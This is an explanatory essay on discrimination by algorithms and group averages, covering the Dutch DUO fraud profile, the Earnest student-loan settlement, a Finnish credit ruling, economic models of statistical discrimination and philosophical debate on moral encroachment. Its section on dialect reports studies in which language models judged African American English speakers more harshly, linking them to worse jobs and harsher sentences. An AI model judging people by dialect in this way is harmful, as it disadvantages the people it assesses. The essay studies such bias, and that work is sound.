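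The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and later said it would reverse the decisions based on the system. Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* puts the cost of the compensation scheme at €80 million. The scheme gives €500 each to about 12,000 students whom inspectors visited and €2,000 each to 10,000 who lost money or faced other sanctions.

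Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission has since urged the government to stop such profiling and check either a random selection of people or everyone. Random checks are the lottery in Lam's scheme. They would catch fewer cheats per visit if distance does predict fraud, but they would produce the data DUO needed to test whether it does.

### A school's default rate in a loan model

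In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. One of the disputed inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on this rate until September 2017. The office alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalized as a result, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking the law.

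The refinancing model was at first a scorecard, and people at Earnest picked the inputs and weights they expected to predict default. In that respect it resembled DUO's profile more than a trained model, although the office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents the case as one about artificial intelligence.

A college's default rate is also a harder case than the district in the two-district example. It quite possibly predicts whether a graduate will repay, because graduates of the same college face some of the same job prospects. But it also counts classmates' defaults against an applicant with a good record. The allegations include no figures for the size of the racial gap or how well the rate predicted default, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy Earnest gave up by dropping it. The office complained partly that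 Earnest didn't know either, because it allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects.

The office also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model can pass on the effect of an input that the company has already dropped, just as the model in the two-district example passed on the loan officers' preferences. According to the office, when Earnest's staff turned down an applicant, they had to choose the reasons from a menu that at various times left out some of the educational inputs. An applicant who lost points because of their college might therefore have received a letter that gave some other reason.

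Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before considering their ability to repay. The office argues that this rule risked discriminating by national origin. The settlement bars Earnest from using either the rule or the college default rate, and requires it to test its lending models every year.

### Dialect as a proxy in language models

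DUO and Earnest could each have removed a suspect input from a list, but the way a person writes is not a separate input that anyone can remove. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how language models treat African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans.

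They gave the models short texts in the dialect and in standard American English. In part of the experiment, the two versions had the same meaning. For example, one sentence about bad dreams ended "they be feelin too real" and its counterpart ended "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked each model what the person who said the text was like, then compared the adjectives to which the model gave the highest probability for each version.

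Twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated speakers of African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in psychology experiments since 1933. GPT-4's top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When GPT-4 was asked about African Americans by name, its top five were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. Training on human feedback did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect, and it widened the difference between the two sets of answers.

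The prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. They matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English explained the results. The dialect of a statement has no bearing on guilt in a murder case, so it is a nearly pure proxy for the protected attribute.

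Later tests have had mixed results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each expressing the same thing in the two dialects, on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models still rated the African American versions worse, and the difference grew when they rated both versions side by side, as they would when ranking candidates.

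That is the reverse of what Vohra and Ravikiran found with names, where models rated otherwise identical applications equally. When Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialects in the prompt, the bias increased further. The labels make the purpose of the comparison plainer, so the bias doesn't seem to result from models failing to recognise a test of bias.

They also tried to reduce the difference by training models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had received. This worked for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side. An audit that tests one text at a time could therefore pass a system that still ranks people by dialect.

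*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found smaller effects on decisions. Dialect made little difference when Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini had to choose between two jobs for a speaker. The models also answered "unlikely" in 14 or 15 of 15 cases for either dialect when asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble. Samples this small could miss a moderate difference, and none of the models in these two newer tests is among the most capable of late 2026.

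However, the same models, particularly Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred from the African American texts that the speakers had limited schooling, came from a working-class background and lived in a city. If a system stores such guesses in an applicant's file, a later step can use "limited formal education" as an ordinary input, with no record that it was inferred from the applicant's dialect.

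## Statistical discrimination: judging a person by group averages

A language model that infers limited schooling from a speaker's dialect uses what is common in a group to fill in a missing fact about one person. Economists described the same practice among employers half a century earlier. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares an employer to a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or go out. If finding out about the restaurants takes too much trouble, and the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time, always eating out is sensible, even though the hotel would sometimes serve the better meal.

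An employer who believes that women or black applicants are less qualified on average, and who would have to spend a lot to learn about each one, can use sex or skin colour as a proxy for their qualifications. The belief might come from experience, or from the view that hostility in society puts these groups at a disadvantage as they grow up. The employer Phelps describes has no objection to working with anyone and only wants to make a profit.

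### The weighted average

The employer wants to know an applicant's quality but sees only a signal, an imperfect measure such as a test score. In Phelps's model, the score equals the applicant's quality plus a random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate in a convenient form:

estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × score

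Here r is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The employer relies only on the score if the test is perfect (r = 1) and only on the group mean if the score is pure noise (r = 0). For values of r in between, the employer moves each score part of the way towards the group mean, because people with unusually high scores have usually had some luck.

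Suppose that group A has a mean quality of 60 and group B a mean of 50, that r is 0.5 for both, and that one applicant from each group scores 70:

- Group A: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65
- Group B: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60

At any given score, an applicant from group B gets an estimate five points lower (half the difference between the group means) than an applicant from group A. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 60, applicants from group A need a score of 60 and applicants from group B need 70.

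A gap can also arise when the groups are equally good on average. Suppose both groups average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, perhaps because its questions rely on a background that fewer people in group B share.

| Score | Estimate for group A (r = 0.8) | Estimate for group B (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 58 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 42 |

The employer here gives less weight to group B's scores, even though it doesn't think the group is worse on average. That hurts people in group B who did well and helps those who did badly. The average estimate is 50 for both groups, so whether group B loses out depends on the cut-off. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 13% of group A and 6% of group B pass a cut-off of 60, while about 87% of group A and 94% of group B pass a cut-off of 40.

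Competitive jobs therefore favour the group with the more reliable signal. Aigner and Cain give an extreme case in which a test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black applicants, and the employer hires only people whose estimate is above the common average. Half of the white applicants get jobs and none of the black applicants do. In a related result by Cornell and Welch, described in Fang and Moro's *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), the chance that the better-measured group takes every job approaches one as the number of candidates per job rises.

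Phelps mentions unequal test error only briefly, as "a further case". For most of the paper, he assumes that quality varies more among black applicants, which makes their scores more reliable. The employer therefore rates a black applicant with a very high score above a white applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain find Phelps's assumption about quality unappealing because the SAT, the US college admissions test, predicted black students' grades less well than white students'.

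They also deny that either example shows discrimination in the economic sense, which to them means unequal pay for equal productivity. In both examples, people with the same estimate get the same treatment, and the estimates are right on average among people with the same score in the same group. But they acknowledge that in the first example, people whose true quality is 70 get an average estimate of 65 if they belong to group A and 60 if they belong to group B. The employer underrates very good people from both groups, but those from group B by twice as much.

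Phelps uses "discrimination" more broadly, writing that it "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." The formula doesn't show whether an accurate average can justify that damage, which is a moral question.

### Low expectations that come true

Phelps takes the difference between the groups as given. In a model from 1973, Kenneth Arrow showed how employers' beliefs could create the difference. As Fang and Moro set it out, a firm has to pay to find out whether a worker is skilled, and competition forces it to pay skilled workers whatever remains after that cost:

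wage = output of a skilled worker − cost of a check / share of the group that is skilled

Suppose a skilled worker produces $100,000 a year and checking whether an applicant is skilled costs $10,000. If 80% of a group is skilled, the firm needs 1.25 checks on average to find one skilled worker and can pay that worker $87,500. If only 40% is skilled, it needs 2.5 checks and can pay $75,000. The lower wage gives the second group less reason to acquire the skill, so fewer of them do, and the low share persists even if both groups find the skill equally easy to learn.

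Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, shifted the analysis from wages to promotion, because unequal pay for the same job is easier to detect than unequal promotion. In their model, workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer sees a test result but not whether the worker trained, and promotes workers whose results meet a standard that depends on what the employer believes about their group.

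An example shows how two beliefs can both turn out to be correct. A trained worker gets a clear pass 40% of the time and an unclear result 60% of the time. An untrained worker gets an unclear result 20% of the time and a clear fail 80% of the time. Promoting an untrained worker costs the employer four times what promoting a trained one brings in, so the employer wants to be at least 80% sure that a worker is trained before promoting them. In both groups, workers' individual training costs are evenly distributed between zero and the full value of the promotion.

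| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers expect to be trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 92% | 67% |
| Employers' decision on unclear results | Promote | Don't promote |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Share for whom training is worth the cost | 80% | 40% |
| Share who get promoted | 84% | 16% |

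The employers' expectations are accurate in both columns. Training raises a worker's chance of promotion by 80 percentage points in group A but by only 40 in group B, so half as many people in group B train. An employer checking the records would find that group B is less skilled on average, and might wrongly attribute this to a trait of its members.

Even an employer who understood all this couldn't fix it alone. If the employer also promoted group B workers with unclear results, it would add 24 trained workers and 12 untrained ones for every 100 workers in the group, and it would lose twice as much on the 12 as it gained on the 24. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's standard hardly affects their decision. If all employers adopted the more generous standard together, 80% of group B would train, and the gains from that standard would cover the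 losses. A software company whose model most employers use might be better able to fix the problem than any single employer, because changing the model's cut-off would change the standard that most workers expect.

Coate and Loury found that when a government requires equal promotion rates, the stereotype sometimes disappears and sometimes persists. If employers comply by promoting people from group B who have poor test results, members of that group may see little point in training, and the belief that they are less skilled stays correct. Requiring employers to treat people with equal test results equally would work better in the model, but a regulator usually can't see everything an employer relied on.

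A less reliable signal can also discourage training, even if employers begin with the same opinion of both groups. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which people invest in their skills in proportion to the reliability of the signal. If the reliability were 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, group B would invest half as much, because employers would notice only half as much of any improvement.

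### Dislike and mistaken beliefs

Gary Becker's older theory of taste-based discrimination attributes unequal treatment to dislike. Employers who dislike a group will give up some profit to avoid hiring its members. They might hire anyone from group A with an estimated quality of 60 but require 65 from group B, and so turn away people from group B who would have done better work than some of those they hire from group A. Competitors who don't share the dislike can hire these people and make more money, so competition should reduce this kind of discrimination. Employers who discriminate statistically on accurate averages give up no such profit, so competition puts no comparable pressure on them to stop.

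An employer who doesn't dislike a group can also be wrong about its average. Aigner and Cain thought such mistakes could hardly explain lasting discrimination, because firms that overpay one group and underpay another lose out to firms that judge better. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, are less confident that such mistakes get corrected. An employer who hires few people from a group learns little about how others in it would have performed, and firms may be unwilling to bear the cost of hiring people just to find out.

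Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether the discrimination came from taste or statistical reasoning. Fewer than 7% tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were correct.

This matters because the three sources can produce identical decisions. In Phelps's formula with r = 0.5, an employer who requires an estimate of 60 and believes that a group's mean is 60 will hire its members if they score at least 60. Suppose an auditor finds that the employer does this for group A but requires a score of 70 from group B. At least four explanations fit:

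| Source | True mean of group B | Mean the employer believes | Estimate required of group B | Score required of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Taste | 60 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Some of each of the last two | 60 | 55 | 62.5 | 70 |

If data on how people perform after being hired show that both groups have a mean of 60, the auditor can rule out the first explanation but can't choose among the other three. Researchers who assume that employers know the true averages will choose taste as the explanation, and will sometimes be wrong.

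Bohren and colleagues showed this with an experiment. Some participants, the workers, answered a series of questions. Others, the employers, saw 20 profiles that gave each worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as favourite films, and stated the most they would pay to hire that person. An employer earned more if the worker had answered more questions correctly, but the profiles didn't show how many each worker got right.

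The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, though the two groups had done equally well, so a standard analysis would have indicated a dislike of Americans. They also offered less to women than to men, but the difference was smaller than the real difference in performance, so the same analysis would have indicated a dislike of men. When the researchers asked the employers how well they thought each group had done, the employers said that Americans had done much worse than Indians and that women had done only slightly worse than men. These mistaken beliefs explained most of the supposed preference for Indians and a large part of the gender gap in offers.

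When the researchers told the employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers, the offers shifted in the direction those averages implied. Bohren and colleagues suggest using this test to tell an honest mistake from a belief used to hide hostility, since a hostile employer would probably not change their offers. The experiment used a quiz and small payments, so it shows that the usual inference can fail but gives little idea of how often it fails in real labour markets.

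Another way to separate taste from belief is to give the employer more scores of the same kind for each applicant. The more scores there are, the less the employer's beliefs about the group matter. In the table, the score required of group B would fall towards 60 in the first two rows but towards 65 in the third. This method can't be used to tell accurate beliefs from inaccurate ones.

The same difficulty affects audits of language models. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favoured Black names, but a difference in callbacks alone can't show whether a model has learned an accurate average, a false one or something closer to a preference. The applicants were fictitious, so there was no job performance to compare with the decisions. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected, which would be more like changing the cut-off than changing the model's estimates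 of applicants. Asking for those estimates separately from the decisions can help. In the small test of dialect, the models' estimates of schooling differed between dialects, but their choices of job hardly did.

### How a trained model arrives at the same formula

Aigner and Cain point out that Phelps's formula is a least-squares regression, the standard method of fitting a line to past records. If a developer fitted one to a large set of people from the first example, with their scores, their groups and their actual performance, the result would be:

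estimate = 30 + 0.5 × score − 5 (if in group B)

The training algorithm learns the five-point deduction for group B from the data, just as the deduction for women in the Austrian employment model came from data. A developer doesn't have to specify that group B has a lower mean. In the example with unequal reliabilities, a fixed deduction wouldn't be enough, because the score should count for less in group B. A developer can add a term for that difference, and more flexible kinds of model can learn it without an added term.

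In a broad sense, every prediction of this kind judges a person by an average. The estimate for someone who scores 70 is based on how other people who scored 70 performed. Aigner and Cain raise this objection to a definition by the economist Lester Thurow, who contrasted judging people by their group's average characteristics with judging them by their own. They ask whether a person's age or test score is the person's own characteristic or just marks membership of the group with that age or score. The usual answer is to reserve the term "statistical discrimination" for categories such as race and sex, so whether it applies depends on which categories society protects as well as on the mathematics.

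A scoring model is in one way easier to examine than a human employer. Its estimate and cut-off are separate numbers, so an auditor can check whether members of each group perform as well as the model predicted, and whether everyone faces the same cut-off. But this works only if the records show how people actually performed. A model that accurately predicts the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers reproduces their prejudice, and data such as arrest records can also reflect the effects of earlier discrimination.

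### More data about the person

The formula suggests a partial remedy. If an employer averages n test scores with independent errors, each with reliability r, the reliability of the average is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table applies this to the first example, where the group means are 60 and 50 and a single test has a reliability of 0.5. Both applicants have an average score of 70.

| Number of tests | Reliability of the average | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B |
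|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 68 | 66 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 69 | 68 |

With nine tests, the weight on the group mean falls from 50% to 10% and the gap shrinks from five points to one. A bank can get a similar effect by looking at an applicant's income, debts and payment record. But the gap never reaches zero, and it shrinks this much only if the errors are independent. If someone does badly on all nine tests because they are in a second language, averaging the scores leaves most of that error in place.

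The extra data also has to exist for everyone. A person who has never had a loan has no repayment record, so a model has less data about them and puts more weight on whatever group information it has.

### Too few people to learn from

A minority group often makes up a small part of the training data, which can make a model less reliable for its members even when the developer treats everyone alike. In the example with equal means and reliabilities of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, suppose 95% of the training data comes from group A. If the developer fits one weight on the score for everyone, that weight is about 0.76, which is close to the right value for group A but nearly twice the right value for group B.

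A person from group B who scores 30 then gets an estimate of about 35, when the accurate estimate is 42. One who scores 70 gets about 65, when the accurate estimate is 58. The first may be denied a loan they could have repaid, and the second may get one they can't afford. The model doesn't use group labels, and its average estimate for group B is still right, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem.

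Fitting the groups separately fixes this only if each group has enough people. If quality has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 2,500 people is typically within about 0.2 points of the group's true mean, but the average of 25 people can easily be off by 2 points, and sometimes by 4. With a reliability of 0.4, the group mean gets 60% of the weight, so a 4-point error shifts every member's estimate by 2.4 points. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination that arises by chance, even though the developer holds no stereotype.

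Such errors can also be self-perpetuating. A bank that underestimates how likely a group's members are to repay lends to fewer of them, and it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. The next model then has just as little data about the group.

### The Finnish credit decision

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, and he asked it to justify its decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman asked the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal to investigate the case.

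Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a case summary from the European network of equality bodies, describes a statistical algorithm that scored a credit applicant by gender, age, language and place of residence without assessing his own finances. The tribunal ruled that this was direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the applicant was disadvantaged by a combination of protected attributes. It threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if the practice continued. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018. The Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain to the applicant the logic of its automated decisions and their consequences for him.

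In terms of Phelps's formula, the lender gave the applicant's own ability to pay a weight of zero and used only the average for people like him. Combining four attributes makes the group narrower than "men" or "people in their thirties", and its average is probably a better guide to his ability to pay. But two men of the same age and language in the same district would have had identical inputs even if one had savings and the other had large debts.

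In an earlier notice on the case, Equinet faulted the lender for not assessing the applicant's solvency. Checking his income and debts would have reduced the weight on his sex, age and language, perhaps by a lot, but the score would still have included them. The discrimination could therefore have remained direct as well as statistical. A lender that wants to avoid both would have to drop these attributes and collect enough information about each applicant to assess solvency without them.

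Even after the decision, some Finnish lenders had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation. FIN-FSA (2026), Finland's financial supervisor, reported this in April 2026 after reviewing how lenders assess consumers' creditworthiness.

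## Whether accurate group averages justify judging an individual by them

Philosophers disagree about whether an employer or lender may judge a person by an accurate group average. Their dispute covers two easily confused questions: what someone may believe about a person because of a group average, and what they may do because of it.

Suppose Ann and Beth each apply for a $10,000 loan. Their incomes, debts and payment histories are the same, but they belong to different ethnic groups. Among past borrowers with records like theirs, 4% of Ann's group defaulted and 8% of Beth's did. The lender earns $600 when a borrower repays and loses $9,400 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of 6%. On average, it will make $200 on a borrower like Ann and lose $200 on one like Beth. Legality aside, should the lender turn Beth down?

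### The case for using the average

*On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) begins with an example from a CIA manual on analysing intelligence. A pilot who identifies fighter planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of every 100 planes, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 planes identified as Cambodian, or 41%, would be Cambodian. Most people still think the pilot is probably right, because they neglect the base rate, which is the share of planes of each kind.

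A lender that ignores Ann's and Beth's groups also neglects a base rate. If half its applicants come from each group, it will estimate both women's risk at 6%, which is too high for Ann and too low for Beth. If it lends to 1,000 people like Ann and 1,000 like Beth, it will break even. Lending only to those like Ann would make it $200,000, but it would turn away 1,000 people like Beth, 920 of whom would have repaid.

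The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended decisions of this kind in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. He argued that evidence that seems to be about one person usually depends on generalisations too. Beth's clean payment history counts in her favour only because people with clean histories tend to repay. But he thought there could be good reason to exclude race even when a generalisation based on it is accurate, partly because people tend to give race more weight than the evidence supports.

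Gendler is less comfortable with the conclusion. Her main example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. The woman had wronged him, but Gendler argues that she hadn't neglected the base rate.

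Gendler draws the "sad conclusion" from cases like this that it seems impossible to be "both rational and equitable" in a society structured by race. People can either ignore true information about groups and reason worse, or absorb it and acquire associations that they reject and have to keep suppressing.

The Cosmos Club case, however, is a weak example of rational belief. Gardiner points out in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that the attendants wore uniforms, while Franklin did not and was 80 years old. Someone who used all the evidence would probably have realised that he wasn't an attendant. The loan example avoids this problem because Ann and Beth have the same record.

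Gendler also describes a way for a lender to be fair without ignoring the figures. She cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which most people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler calls this self-censorship, but grants that someone could consider the figures and then set them aside because they think spreading the risk is fairer. The lender could likewise believe that Beth's risk is 8% and still offer her the same loan as Ann. It would lose $200 on average, but its beliefs would be as accurate as before.

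This doesn't help a loan officer whose associations affect decisions without the officer noticing. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies to Gendler that people can arrange their surroundings so that what they know about groups doesn't affect their decisions. A lender could do this by letting only its audit department see default rates by group and hiding applicants' groups from its loan officers.

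### Treating Beth as an individual

Beth might complain that the lender is judging her as a member of a group instead of as an individual. Taken literally, this complaint would also rule out inferring anything from her payment history, and the lender would have nothing left to base a decision on.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen therefore gives the requirement a weaker meaning. Roughly, a lender treats Beth as an individual if it uses all the relevant information it can reasonably get, including statistics. The Finnish lender that scored a man by his age, sex, language and address failed this test because it didn't look at his finances. A lender that studies Beth's finances and also considers her group's default rate passes, while one that leaves out the group rate may fail. So on this account the lender should believe the 8% figure, and if turning Beth down is wrong, the reason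 must be something else, such as the harm it does.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the requirement doesn't forbid generalising from groups. It demands a kind of respect for people as individuals, which Eidelson explains in a later *Yale Law Journal* article as taking due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" reveal about her. If Beth has spent years paying off a debt, the lender has to give that proper weight. If it does, it doesn't necessarily disrespect her by also drawing an inference from her race.

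That may seem too lenient on the lender, since Beth has made the same choices as Ann and is denied the loan only because of her group. A defender of Eidelson's view could reply that when a group average would decide the outcome, taking due account of Beth's choices includes looking for evidence of others, such as how she has managed her rent. But if that evidence is also the same for both women, the view gives Beth no further protection.

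The two definitions differ on how much having hundreds of inputs helps a model treat Beth as an individual. Every relevant input helps under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Under Eidelson's, what the inputs describe matters more than how many there are. Three hundred facts about her phone, her district and the time of day she applied might reveal less about how she has chosen to live than five facts about how she handled earlier debts.

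The philosopher Rima Basu makes a more radical objection. According to Gardiner, Basu thinks it is a moral mistake to treat people as objects of study and prediction, as Sherlock Holmes does, even if the conclusion is as harmless as what someone ate for breakfast. This objection is plausible when a dinner guest keeps making deductions about people. It is less convincing against a lender, because Beth has asked the lender to judge whether she will repay, and because the objection would apply equally to a prediction from her payment history.

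### When a belief could wrong someone

Basu, Mark Schroeder, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger reject Gendler's dilemma in a different way, by arguing that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On this view, called moral encroachment, a belief that could wrong someone needs stronger evidence than a harmless one. Schroeder argues that the woman at the Cosmos Club needed better evidence than the base rate, because assuming that a black man at a Washington club is staff adds to a long history of injustice. If he is right, her belief was irrational as well as insulting, and being rational didn't require her to be unfair.

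Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, uses a legal example to show that a high probability isn't always enough to justify holding someone liable. A bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold that company liable on this figure alone. In a second case, two companies own equal numbers of buses, and an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to one of them. Holding that company liable seems acceptable, even though it is less likely to be responsible than the company in the first case.

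Bolinger distinguishes having a degree of confidence in a claim from accepting it. Accepting a claim means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. One condition for accepting a claim is that being certain of it wouldn't change what it is best to do. The lender would lend to Beth if it were certain she would repay. At 92% confidence, lending to her loses money on average, so the lender can't take her repayment for granted. It also can't take for granted that she will default, because it thinks that is unlikely.

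But the lender can refuse Beth without accepting either claim. It needs only to believe that she is twice as likely as Ann to default. Ross writes in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality* that people can apparently form such comparative beliefs rationally from unfavourable statistics, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. A higher standard for outright belief therefore does little to protect Beth. Moss would extend the standard to beliefs about probability, because she thinks people must bear in mind that someone may differ from a typical member of their group. The lender could reply that an 8% estimate already allows for the 92 people in 100 who repay.

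The wrong done to other people can affect the decision more directly. Bolinger counts it when she ranks actions, even if the person deciding doesn't care about it. Suppose the lender puts a dollar value on the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusing Beth has a 92% chance of causing that harm, while lending to her costs $200 on average. Lending is then the better choice if the harm is valued at more than about $217, and the lender's estimate of her risk stays at 8%.

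Bolinger also argues that relying on generalisations about a group exposes its members to more than their share of mistakes. If every lender in town uses the same figures, they will all refuse Beth, although she would probably have repaid any of them. This is a reason to count the harm of a refusal as greater than its effect on a single application.

Gardiner objects that the examples don't require moral encroachment. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, it is reasonable to believe that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not to conclude outright that it was. Nobody's feelings are at stake, so the ordinary rules of evidence must explain the difference. By the same rules, an 8% risk doesn't justify believing that Beth will default.

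Gardiner also argues that the view makes people's beliefs less coherent. Most defenders of moral encroachment demand more evidence for beliefs that disadvantage a marginalised group than for beliefs that favour it or reflect badly on a privileged group. But if half the borrowers default at a rate of 4% and the overall rate is 6%, the other half must default at 8%. A lender who believes the first two figures can't coherently suspend judgement about the third. A defender could reply that the lender should accept all three figures about the groups and refuse only to apply the 8% rate to Beth. The lender would then need a reason to keep applying the 4% rate to Ann.

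High moral stakes may also make some beliefs easier to justify. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes racial generalisations where this seems to be true of the beliefs drawn from them. If so, the view that moral stakes affect justification doesn't always support more caution about judging people by race.

Basu's practical advice doesn't depend on settling any of this. She writes that if the best evidence about someone results from an unjust policy, "you still need to look for more evidence". For the lender, this means finding out more about Beth before using her group's average. But asking only Beth's group for extra documents would put a new burden on them, so the lender would have to ask Ann as well.

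### A true average and the wrong comparison

Further evidence, such as which past borrowers had savings, could show the lender that the comparison between the two groups was poor to begin with.

| | Group A (Ann's) | Group B (Beth's) | Default rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with savings | 750 | 250 | 2% |
| Borrowers without savings | 250 | 750 | 10% |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6% |

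These figures give the original averages. Group A has 15 defaults among people with savings and 25 among people without, or 4% overall. Group B has 5 and 75, or 8%. But once the lender knows whether someone has savings, knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction. If Beth has savings, her risk is 2%, and if Ann has none, hers is 10%. Lending only to people with savings earns the lender an average of $400 a loan, twice what it made by lending only to group A, so the argument from accuracy now supports ignoring the group.

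Gardiner thinks people often pick the wrong comparison class, the set of people whose average they apply to an individual, because race and sex are so noticeable. She describes a consultant who knows that most women at a firm are administrative assistants and assumes that a woman in the corridor is one. He could have compared her with older employees, or with people who come out of private offices, and reached a different estimate.

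But narrowing the class has limits. In Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Munton, a philosopher, says that statistics become more useless in some ways as they improve, because they end up applying to a single individual. Long before a class narrows to one person, a lender will have too few past borrowers in it to estimate a default rate reliably.

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, identifies another mistake that people can make with a true statistic. A statistic has to be not only accurate but projectable, meaning that it can be extended to new cases. Hear This Idea illustrates this with Dalmatians, assuming that most in the UK are infertile. Someone might conclude that a friend's Dalmatian doesn't need spaying, but the infertile ones are infertile because their owners had them spayed, so the figure doesn't apply to a dog that hasn't had the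 operation. According to Munton, people make unstated assumptions about where a statistic applies, and those assumptions can be wrong even if the statistic is right.

The 8% default rate could mislead the lender in the same way. Suppose many people in Beth's group worked at a factory that closed while the lender was collecting its data. The rate would then be accurate for those years but too high for someone applying now with a steady job elsewhere. If the lender thinks the rate shows that people in Beth's group are careless with money, it will expect the same rate after the local economy recovers. On Munton's account, the lender should believe only that 8% of these borrowers defaulted under these conditions.

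This criticism doesn't apply to a careful lender. A lender projects the figure about as safely as anyone can if nothing has changed, it has no theory about why the rates differ, and it uses them only to predict next month's loans in the same town. Gardiner notes that Munton doesn't examine how general statistics apply to individuals. Munton's argument therefore gives the lender reasons to test and update its figures, but no reason to lend to Beth if the 8% figure proves accurate.

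Gardiner adds that the moral quality of a belief depends on what else the person believes. She gives the example of European waiters who expect large tips from American diners. The waiters know that Americans tip more at home, so they don't think Americans are especially virtuous. Similarly, one lender could connect the 8% with low wages and another with bad character. Gardiner would judge the two lenders' beliefs differently, though Beth may not notice the difference if both refuse her.

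### Demeaning people and adding to past injustice

A lender that decided by savings instead of by group would still lend to 75% of group A and only 25% of group B. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, has proposed two accounts of what can be wrong with accurate decisions, and they differ on whether deciding by savings is an improvement.

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether it does so depends on the history and standing of the group, not on what the decision-maker intends or whether the figures are accurate. Refusing Beth because of her ethnic group could demean her if lenders have long excluded that group, so the lender shouldn't act on the 8% figure, though it can still believe it. Refusing her because she has no savings probably wouldn't demean her,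 even if her risk were the same.

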